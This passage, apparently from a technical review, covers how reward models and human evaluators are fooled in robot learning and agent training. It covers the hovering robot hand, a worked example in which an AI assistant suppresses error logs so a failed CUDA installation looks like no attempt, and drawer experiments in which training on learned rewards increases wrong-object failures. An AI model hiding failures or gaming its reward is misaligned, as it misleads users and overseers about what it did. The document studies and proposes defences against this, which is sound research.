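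OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth. The post doesn't report how often the hand really grasped the object before or after this change. DeepMind (2020) later used the case as an example of inaccurate human feedback. That feedback, though inaccurate, may still have been the most sensible answer for the picture the evaluators saw.

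### Why scepticism is not enough

Evaluators who know about the trick can't prevent it by giving the image less credit if a real grasp and a hovering hand look exactly the same on camera. Suppose this image earns a credit of c and every other image earns 0. One policy tries to grasp and produces the image in 60% of its attempts, always with a real grasp. Another hovers and produces it in 90%. The policies average 0.6c and 0.9c, so hovering earns more whenever c is positive, even if c is only 0.01. If c is 0, the robot has no reason to grasp anything, and if c is negative, it learns to keep its hand away from the object.

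Well-calibrated beliefs don't help either. If the evaluator sees equally many attempts by both policies, 40% of the ambiguous images show a real grasp, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. Giving each ambiguous image a credit of 0.4 is then correct on average, but grasping still gets 0.24 and hovering gets 0.36.

Lang and colleagues give a formal example in which the agent never learns the best action, however the evaluators answer the comparisons. Two outcomes, one better than the other, look the same in the image. One action usually leads to the better outcome but occasionally to a third, visibly different one, while another action always leads to the worse outcome. If the evaluators favour the shared image, the agent learns the action that produces it most reliably, which is the wrong one. If they favour the third outcome, the agent learns to aim for that instead.

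Giving ambiguous images less credit can help if a real grasp can look different from hovering. Suppose the robot can also grasp from the side, in full view of the camera, but succeeds only 50% of the time. A visible grasp earns 1, so the side grasp averages 0.5, and hovering beats it only if the ambiguous image earns more than 0.56. If that image earns 0.4, training favours the side grasp. The robot then picks objects up, though less often than it would from the front.

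### Training toward what the evaluator believes

In the theory of Lang and colleagues, training maximises the worth the evaluator believes in rather than the true worth. They measure the evaluator's mistakes with two averages over a policy's attempts. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates an attempt, counting underrated attempts as 0. The underestimation error is the average amount by which the evaluator underrates an attempt, counting overrated attempts as 0.

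A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than a reference policy and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but is actually worse. The reference here is the truly best policy. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The outcomes are worth 11 for installing both, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one. The CUDA installation works half the time, and a user who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden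 failure. Such a log therefore seems worth −2 to the user, the average of 1 and −5.

| Policy | Value of a success | Value of a failure | True average | Average as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5, but looks like −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training favours hiding the errors unless the user is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, because the user then rates the silent log below −4. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

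In the overjustification example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious user assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can print a long log to show that it installed NumPy, but the user dislikes reading long logs. If the user thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent installation succeeded, training leads the assistant to print the long log, even though a quiet installation would have been better. The robot makes a similar trade when it grasps from the side, which keeps it in view but lowers its success rate.

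The researchers prove that, leaving ties aside, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent worth minus its true worth equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best one, because its apparent worth is higher and its true worth is lower. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The hovering hand has both. With a credit of 0.4, the evaluator overrates it by 0.36 on average, but would have underrated the grasping hand by 0.36.

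### When the true goal can be recovered

The learning algorithm could in principle correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation, that the evaluator's choices follow the usual comparison formula applied to expected worth, and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons. It can then infer from those comparisons how much every observed sequence seems to be worth to the evaluator, up to a constant.

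The algorithm can recover the true worth G, again up to a constant, exactly when

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}.

**B** converts the return G of each state sequence into the expected return of each observation sequence. Its kernel, ker **B**, contains the changes to G that leave every expected return, and therefore the evaluator's answers, the same. **Γ** adds up the rewards of individual states, so im **Γ** contains only the changes to G that some set of state rewards could produce. If a nonzero change belongs to both sets, no amount of feedback can rule it out.

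Suppose the evaluator thinks the ambiguous image of the grasping robot has a 40% chance of showing a real grasp, and values it at 0.4. That value fits a reward of 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering, but it also fits a reward of 0 for grasping and about 0.67 for hovering. More comparisons of the same image can't distinguish these two possibilities, but longer clips might. If the hand then rises and the object either comes with it or stays on the table, the evaluator can tell whether the hand had grasped it, which further constrains the rewards.

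The researchers tested this correction in four versions of the software tasks.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's view of a silent log | Ordinary training | Training that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Tries to install, errors shown | Stops after the drivers |
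| NumPy | 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly |

Modelling beliefs led to the best policy in the last three cases, where ordinary training failed. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second case to luck. On the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the answers determine only an average of the two rewards. In the second row, suspicion stopped the assistant from hiding errors, but it also made stopping early look like a hidden failure, so the assistant attempted an installation that would probably fail.

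These evaluators were artificial, and the researchers had specified their beliefs. Real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex scene. The paper proves that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered worth, but this holds only if there is no ambiguity to begin with. With ambiguity, a reward that fits all the answers can lead to a policy even worse than the one from ordinary training.

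### Missing from the picture, or misread

A judge can miss a failure because the image does not show it or because the judge misreads the image, as when a reward model accepts the wrong drawer although the camera shows which one opened. One way to tell these cases apart is to give the same images to an expert with unlimited time. If the expert can see the failure, a better judge or more training data may solve the problem. If not, the judge needs different observations.

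The grasping hand may have been a borderline case. The original clips probably contained some evidence of depth, since a hand closer to the camera looks larger, but evaluators could hardly use that evidence in a short clip. The white lines made depth much easier to judge.

Models often misread an image when the viewpoint changes. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 14 vision-language models a demonstration and a single image, and asked how much of the task was complete. The image came from either the same camera as the demonstration or a different one. The table shows the average error and how well the scores ordered each recording's images, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

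| Model | Error, same camera → different camera | Ordering, same camera → different camera |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 → 20.5 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 → 30.9 | 0.84 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.1 → 25.2 | 0.82 → 0.61 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 → 15.2 | 0.94 → 0.89 |

ProgressLM-3B, a small model the researchers trained for this purpose, did well on the same images on which much larger models did poorly, so those images must have contained most of the necessary information.

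### A second camera, or a sense of touch

If the information is missing, the obvious remedy is another camera, which doesn't have to reveal every failed grasp. In the example above, hovering looks like a grasp from the first camera in 90% of attempts. If a second camera reveals the failure in more than a third of these, hovering's apparent success rate falls below the 60% that real grasping achieves. However, the policy now trains against both cameras, so it may find positions that look like a grasp from both.

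In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra camera views help a reward model judge attempts at a task. They trained the model on more than 3,400 hours of video and tested it on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures.

| Correct judgments | Stacking | Folding | Clearing | All |
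|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 50 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 83.9% |
| Several views | 56 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 92.8% |

Extra views cut the number of errors from 29 to 13. The researchers say the views helped by getting around occlusion, such as a hand covering the block during stacking, but they don't report how many attempts involved occlusion. Accuracy improved as much on desk clearing as on stacking, so the extra views may also have helped in other ways. The researchers also blame single views for the poor results of two earlier reward models, GVL and VLAC, which were correct less than 40% of the time. That can't be the main reason, since their own model reached 83.9% with one view.

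Cameras can also help the robot itself. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* used three cameras around a robot hand to locate the object it was turning, partly because of occlusion. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tests robot policies when something in the scene hides the relevant objects, and proposes generating a second view from the first instead of adding or moving a camera. The generated view is a guess based on what scenes usually look like, which may help a policy but would be risky for a judge. If a grasp and a hovering hand produce the same image, nothing in that image determines which one the second view should show.

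Touch and force sensors respond to contact that a camera may not see. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining these sensors with images to detect small changes such as an unstable grasp, but they report no experiment. The sensors would register no contact with the object if the hand were only hovering, but an agent could earn a reward based on force alone by pressing its hand against the table. In simulation, researchers can also make the arm transparent or invisible to the judge, as they did in two of the systems described earlier.

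### Judges that may answer "cannot tell"

A judge that has to give a score will give one even when the image doesn't justify it. Zhang and colleagues list occlusion, missing history and poor viewpoints among the reasons progress can be impossible to determine. They warn that an always-confident judge can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

The models in *ProgressLM* could answer "N/A", but most still gave a score in many cases where the demonstration didn't match the image. InternVL-3.5-38B recognised relatively many of these mismatches, but it also answered "N/A" for many images that it could have scored. When the image came from the same camera as the demonstration, it wrongly answered "N/A" 0.5% of the time. With a different camera, this rose to 51.3%, apparently because the angle was unfamiliar. For ProgressLM-3B, the figures were 0.1% and 11.7%.

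These results are little evidence about hidden failures, because the researchers made the unanswerable cases by altering the demonstration or the image so that the two disagreed. A judge can detect that contradiction, but there is none when a hand is in front of an object. To refuse to answer, the judge would have to infer that another state could have produced the same picture.

Tan and colleagues use a gradual form of abstention. Their model estimates progress once by comparing the current images with the start of the task and once by comparing them with the goal. If the estimates disagree, the system gives the new estimate less weight:

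w = exp(−α · Δ²),

where Δ is the difference between the two estimates divided by their average, and α sets how strict the check is. With α = 1, estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 give a weight of 0.97, while 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.24. The check is meant for unfamiliar situations, where the two estimates tend to diverge. It may not catch a convincing fake, because a hovering hand can look unlike the start and like the goal, so both estimates would be high.

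Even when a judge correctly answers "cannot tell", the designer still has to choose what reward the robot gets. If the answer earns 0, the robot gets no reward for hovering, but it also gets none for a real grasp that looks the same. If the system discards these cases, the reward model has no labels for them and may overrate them. A penalty encourages the robot to work in view of the camera. This is useful if a visible grasp is nearly as reliable as a hidden one, but otherwise the robot sacrifices reliability to make its grasp visible, which is called overjustification.

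It may be better to treat the answer as a request for more evidence. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing low-effort judgments based on partial views with higher-effort ones based on full information, and a judge that can flag its own uncertainty could indicate where the higher-effort ones are needed. For the grasping robot, getting more evidence could be as simple as having it lift the object and move it to one side before anyone judges the attempt.

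## When the reward accepts the wrong object: the drawer experiment

A reward model can also reward a failure in full view of the camera, such as opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one. Luo and colleagues use the term *wrong-object failure* for cases where the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object. In October 2026 they published CriticHack, an evaluation setup that measures how often training on a learned reward leads to such failures.

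Researchers usually trust a reward model if it scores successes above failures on test recordings and if the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks in the drawer experiment, yet the robot opened the wrong drawer almost twice as often after training as before.

### Training on a learned reward and on the true one

In the drawer task, the middle drawer must end at least 54 millimetres open, and the upper drawer starts partly open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. Most other failures achieve very little. The simulator's joint record determines the outcome, while the reward model receives only eight frames and the instruction.

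The initial policy was a diffusion policy, which generates movements from random noise, and had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained it further with PPO, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the last frame. A control used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but its reward was the true fraction of the task completed, taken from the simulator.

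The table shows the change in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy, averaged over three to five training runs.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the control's small rise in wrong-object failures could be chance, but the rises under the learned rewards are too large for that. The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. Robometer therefore has a weakness similar to the one its paper criticised in RoboReward, which gave top scores to robots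 that picked up the wrong object.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second starting policy on another drawer layout. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. They then compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one.

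Without further training, the policies behaved similarly on a real Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real arm, the two trained policies differ by 14 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The effect therefore appears there too, but its size is uncertain.

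### How easy failures hide the difficult ones

The usual accuracy measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When the researchers compared successes with wrong-object failures only, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average:

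A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. Against the other 352 failures, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. The average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

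Something close to that happened with the second starting policy. Across 20,992 attempts by this policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, which is worse than guessing. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the agent opened the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", recordings of the middle drawer opening averaged 0.75, while those of the top drawer opening averaged 0.60. Robometer was sensitive to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B made the same error. Robometer's training includes recordings paired with instructions for other tasks, but in most of these pairs the action or scene probably differs too, so the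 model can reject them without checking the object.

On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the policy trained on it. The drawer results do not necessarily contradict this finding, since success rose there too. A more accurate reward model may well produce a more successful policy, but accuracy alone is not enough to predict which failures will become more common as success rises.

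### What becomes more common under optimisation

The explanation uses the exponential reweighting behind selective imitation, with the reward r of a whole attempt in place of the advantage. If β is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference policy, the share of an outcome c changes as follows:

new share of c = old share of c × (average of exp(r/β) over attempts with outcome c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts).

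The example below starts from the real shares in the drawer task but uses rounded, invented scores, with β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × exp(score/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.52 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 46% |

Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score lower than successes. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all the attempts it is compared with. Wrong-object failures score above that average, which is only 0.35 here because most attempts are failures that score 0.2.

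With stronger optimisation (β = 0.1), the shares are 66% successes, 33% wrong-object failures and 2% other failures. Because so few other failures remain, optimising further now mainly shifts share between successes and wrong-object failures, towards whichever scores higher. At β = 0.02, wrong-object failures drop to 6%. If the two top scores were swapped, wrong-object failures would instead rise to 91%, leaving at most 9% successes.

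Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a more restricted experiment, where training only selected among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the familiar form of reward hacking, as when Gumbsch and colleagues' robot never put the nut on the peg. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail mainly in this way. Measuring true success exposes this kind of failure, but it would not have exposed the problem in the main drawer experiment, where the success rate would have looked reassuring.

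The rule is approximate for real training, which can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. For the first starting policy, the rule predicted that Robometer training would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

### Predictions made before training

Because the rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, the researchers could test it in advance on a second task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. A decoy stack therefore replaced a target stack, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

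Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With the blue decoy, the cube's colour mattered more. The researchers predicted the outcome for each of three placements before training.

| Placement | Score, target stacks | Score, decoy stacks | Predicted to grow? | Decoy stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
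| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, a control trained on true success eliminated the decoy stacks, so the task was learnable. In the other two, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%, so a developer who had tested only one of those two placements would have concluded that the reward was safe.

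Luo and colleagues recommend the same comparison as a check before any training. It requires one round of 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, each labeled with its outcome, while one training run takes 5,040 attempts. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. In the hardware trials, the initial policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 on Robometer's scale and all its attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have given a warning from real images too. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

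Still, the check depends on knowing which outcomes compete. In the second stacking placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, while the average of all attempts was 0.34. The comparison used for the drawer task would have wrongly predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. The researchers avoided this mistake because they had studied how the policy chose its cube. The check also covers only failures that someone has defined and that the initial policy already produces.

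### Putting the other drawer back

In a wrong-object failure, the robot is rewarded for moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. The proposed repair removes that movement from the frames before the reward model scores them. After each attempt, the system restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames. It moves the unnamed objects back to where they started, keeps the robot and the named object where they were in that frame, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction.

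If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm pulling at nothing in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer hasn't moved. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The score of successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on the repaired reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals.

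Two controls help explain why the repair works. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, and 47 to 91 of 128 attempts still ended with the decoy on the block. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far.

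The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object but doesn't penalize it. If the robot opens the middle drawer and knocks over a vase, the new frames show the vase still standing. The repair would also fail on tasks that require moving an object the instruction doesn't name. If the instruction were to put the cube in a closed box, the new frames would show the lid shut even after the robot had opened it.

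It also needs the position of every object at every frame, a way to tell which objects the instruction names, and a way to render the altered scene. A simulator provides the positions and the rendering. The policies tested on the real arm were all trained in simulation, so the hardware trials show that the benefit transfers to a real robot, but they don't show that the repair can run on camera images. Training on a real robot would require tracking the objects and editing the images, and a policy might learn to exploit errors in either step.

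People can use the same idea to give feedback. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and have a person move objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm moves away from both, and none of the models tested could learn from this correction that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop was moved instead and the arm's path stayed the same, one of the models learned roughly the right preference. The researchers made the edits themselves, so we don't yet know how well other people would do this.

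### Labels from people or a simulator

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem, because stopping early would have limited the gain in success as well as the rise in wrong-object failures. From the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds and 3.8 after 40, while success had risen by 1.1 and 8.4 points.

A small classifier trained on outcome labels worked much better. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator and used its output as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. The classifier approach requires a new set of labels for every task.

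Most of those labelled attempts came from policies trained during development, including some trained on learned rewards. The classifier's training data therefore included the kinds of failure that optimisation produces. *PAKT* deliberately collects such examples and trains its success classifier on near misses, such as a memory module touching the wrong slot.

The frozen Atari reward models and the outdated classifier in EvoHIL showed why labelling may have to continue during training, but new labels may not remove every error. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models for four rounds, with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added new comparisons and retrained the reward model. Exploitation decreased, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some exploitation remained. Keeping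 the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable than trying to repair one that had already exploited the reward.

The drawer mistake should be easier to correct than many errors in text because a person can see which drawer opened. But people would have to label enough of these failures, and reward models that can't distinguish between the drawers would not help them choose which recordings to inspect.

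### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that this works if the models are unbiased. As the number of models n grows, the result approaches the best achievable one, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that is best according to the biased average.

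Experiments with language models have had similar results. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real cases of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators first improved at school mathematics, but later its accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising.

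The drawer scores suggest that an ensemble would fail there too. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, and RoboReward-8B gave them 0.95, compared with 0.79. Averaging the two models' scores would give wrong-object failures 0.78 and all attempts 0.56, so the check would still predict that these failures become more common. The shared error is unsurprising because both models started from Qwen3-VL and trained partly on the same public robot recordings. Averaging worked well for McKinney and colleagues because their reward models made different accidental errors.

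### Comparing each attempt with a successful one

A recording of a successful attempt shows which drawer should open, which a reward model may fail to work out from the word "middle". *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress against one such recording. Its model compares the robot's last five frames with every short clip of the recording and finds the best match. The reward is 1 if that match is close enough and comes later in the recording than any previous match, and 0 otherwise. An unfamiliar situation therefore brings no reward, even if it looks roughly right.

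The researchers trained a real robot with this reward, with Robometer and with a plain success signal. The table shows successes out of 30 after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

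RARM's requirement for a close match appears to matter. In one pair of folding attempts, RARM gave the failed attempt 50% as much reward as the successful one. Under the same counting rule, Robometer gave it 88% as much. Without the matching requirement, RARM gave the failed attempt 189% as much reward as the successful one.

The success rates don't show how often the robot acted on the wrong object. RARM may have trouble telling similar drawers apart because it learns to match clips even when they are cropped differently. This training makes it less sensitive to small changes in camera position, but an upper drawer looks much like a middle drawer shifted slightly in the image. Yang and colleagues also note that one demonstration doesn't cover other ways of doing a task, and that repeated steps can cause matching errors.

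*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores movement instead of apparent progress. A model trained only on successful recordings uses the instruction and recent frames to predict how the image features should change next. The reward is high if the actual change is similar in direction and size, and negative if the change is in the opposite direction. The paper reports less reward hacking than with progress scores. In the drawer task, this method could still reward the wrong action if the prediction doesn't depend on the word "middle". If the gripper is already holding the upper handle, the model may then predict that the upper drawer should open, and the robot would be rewarded for opening it.
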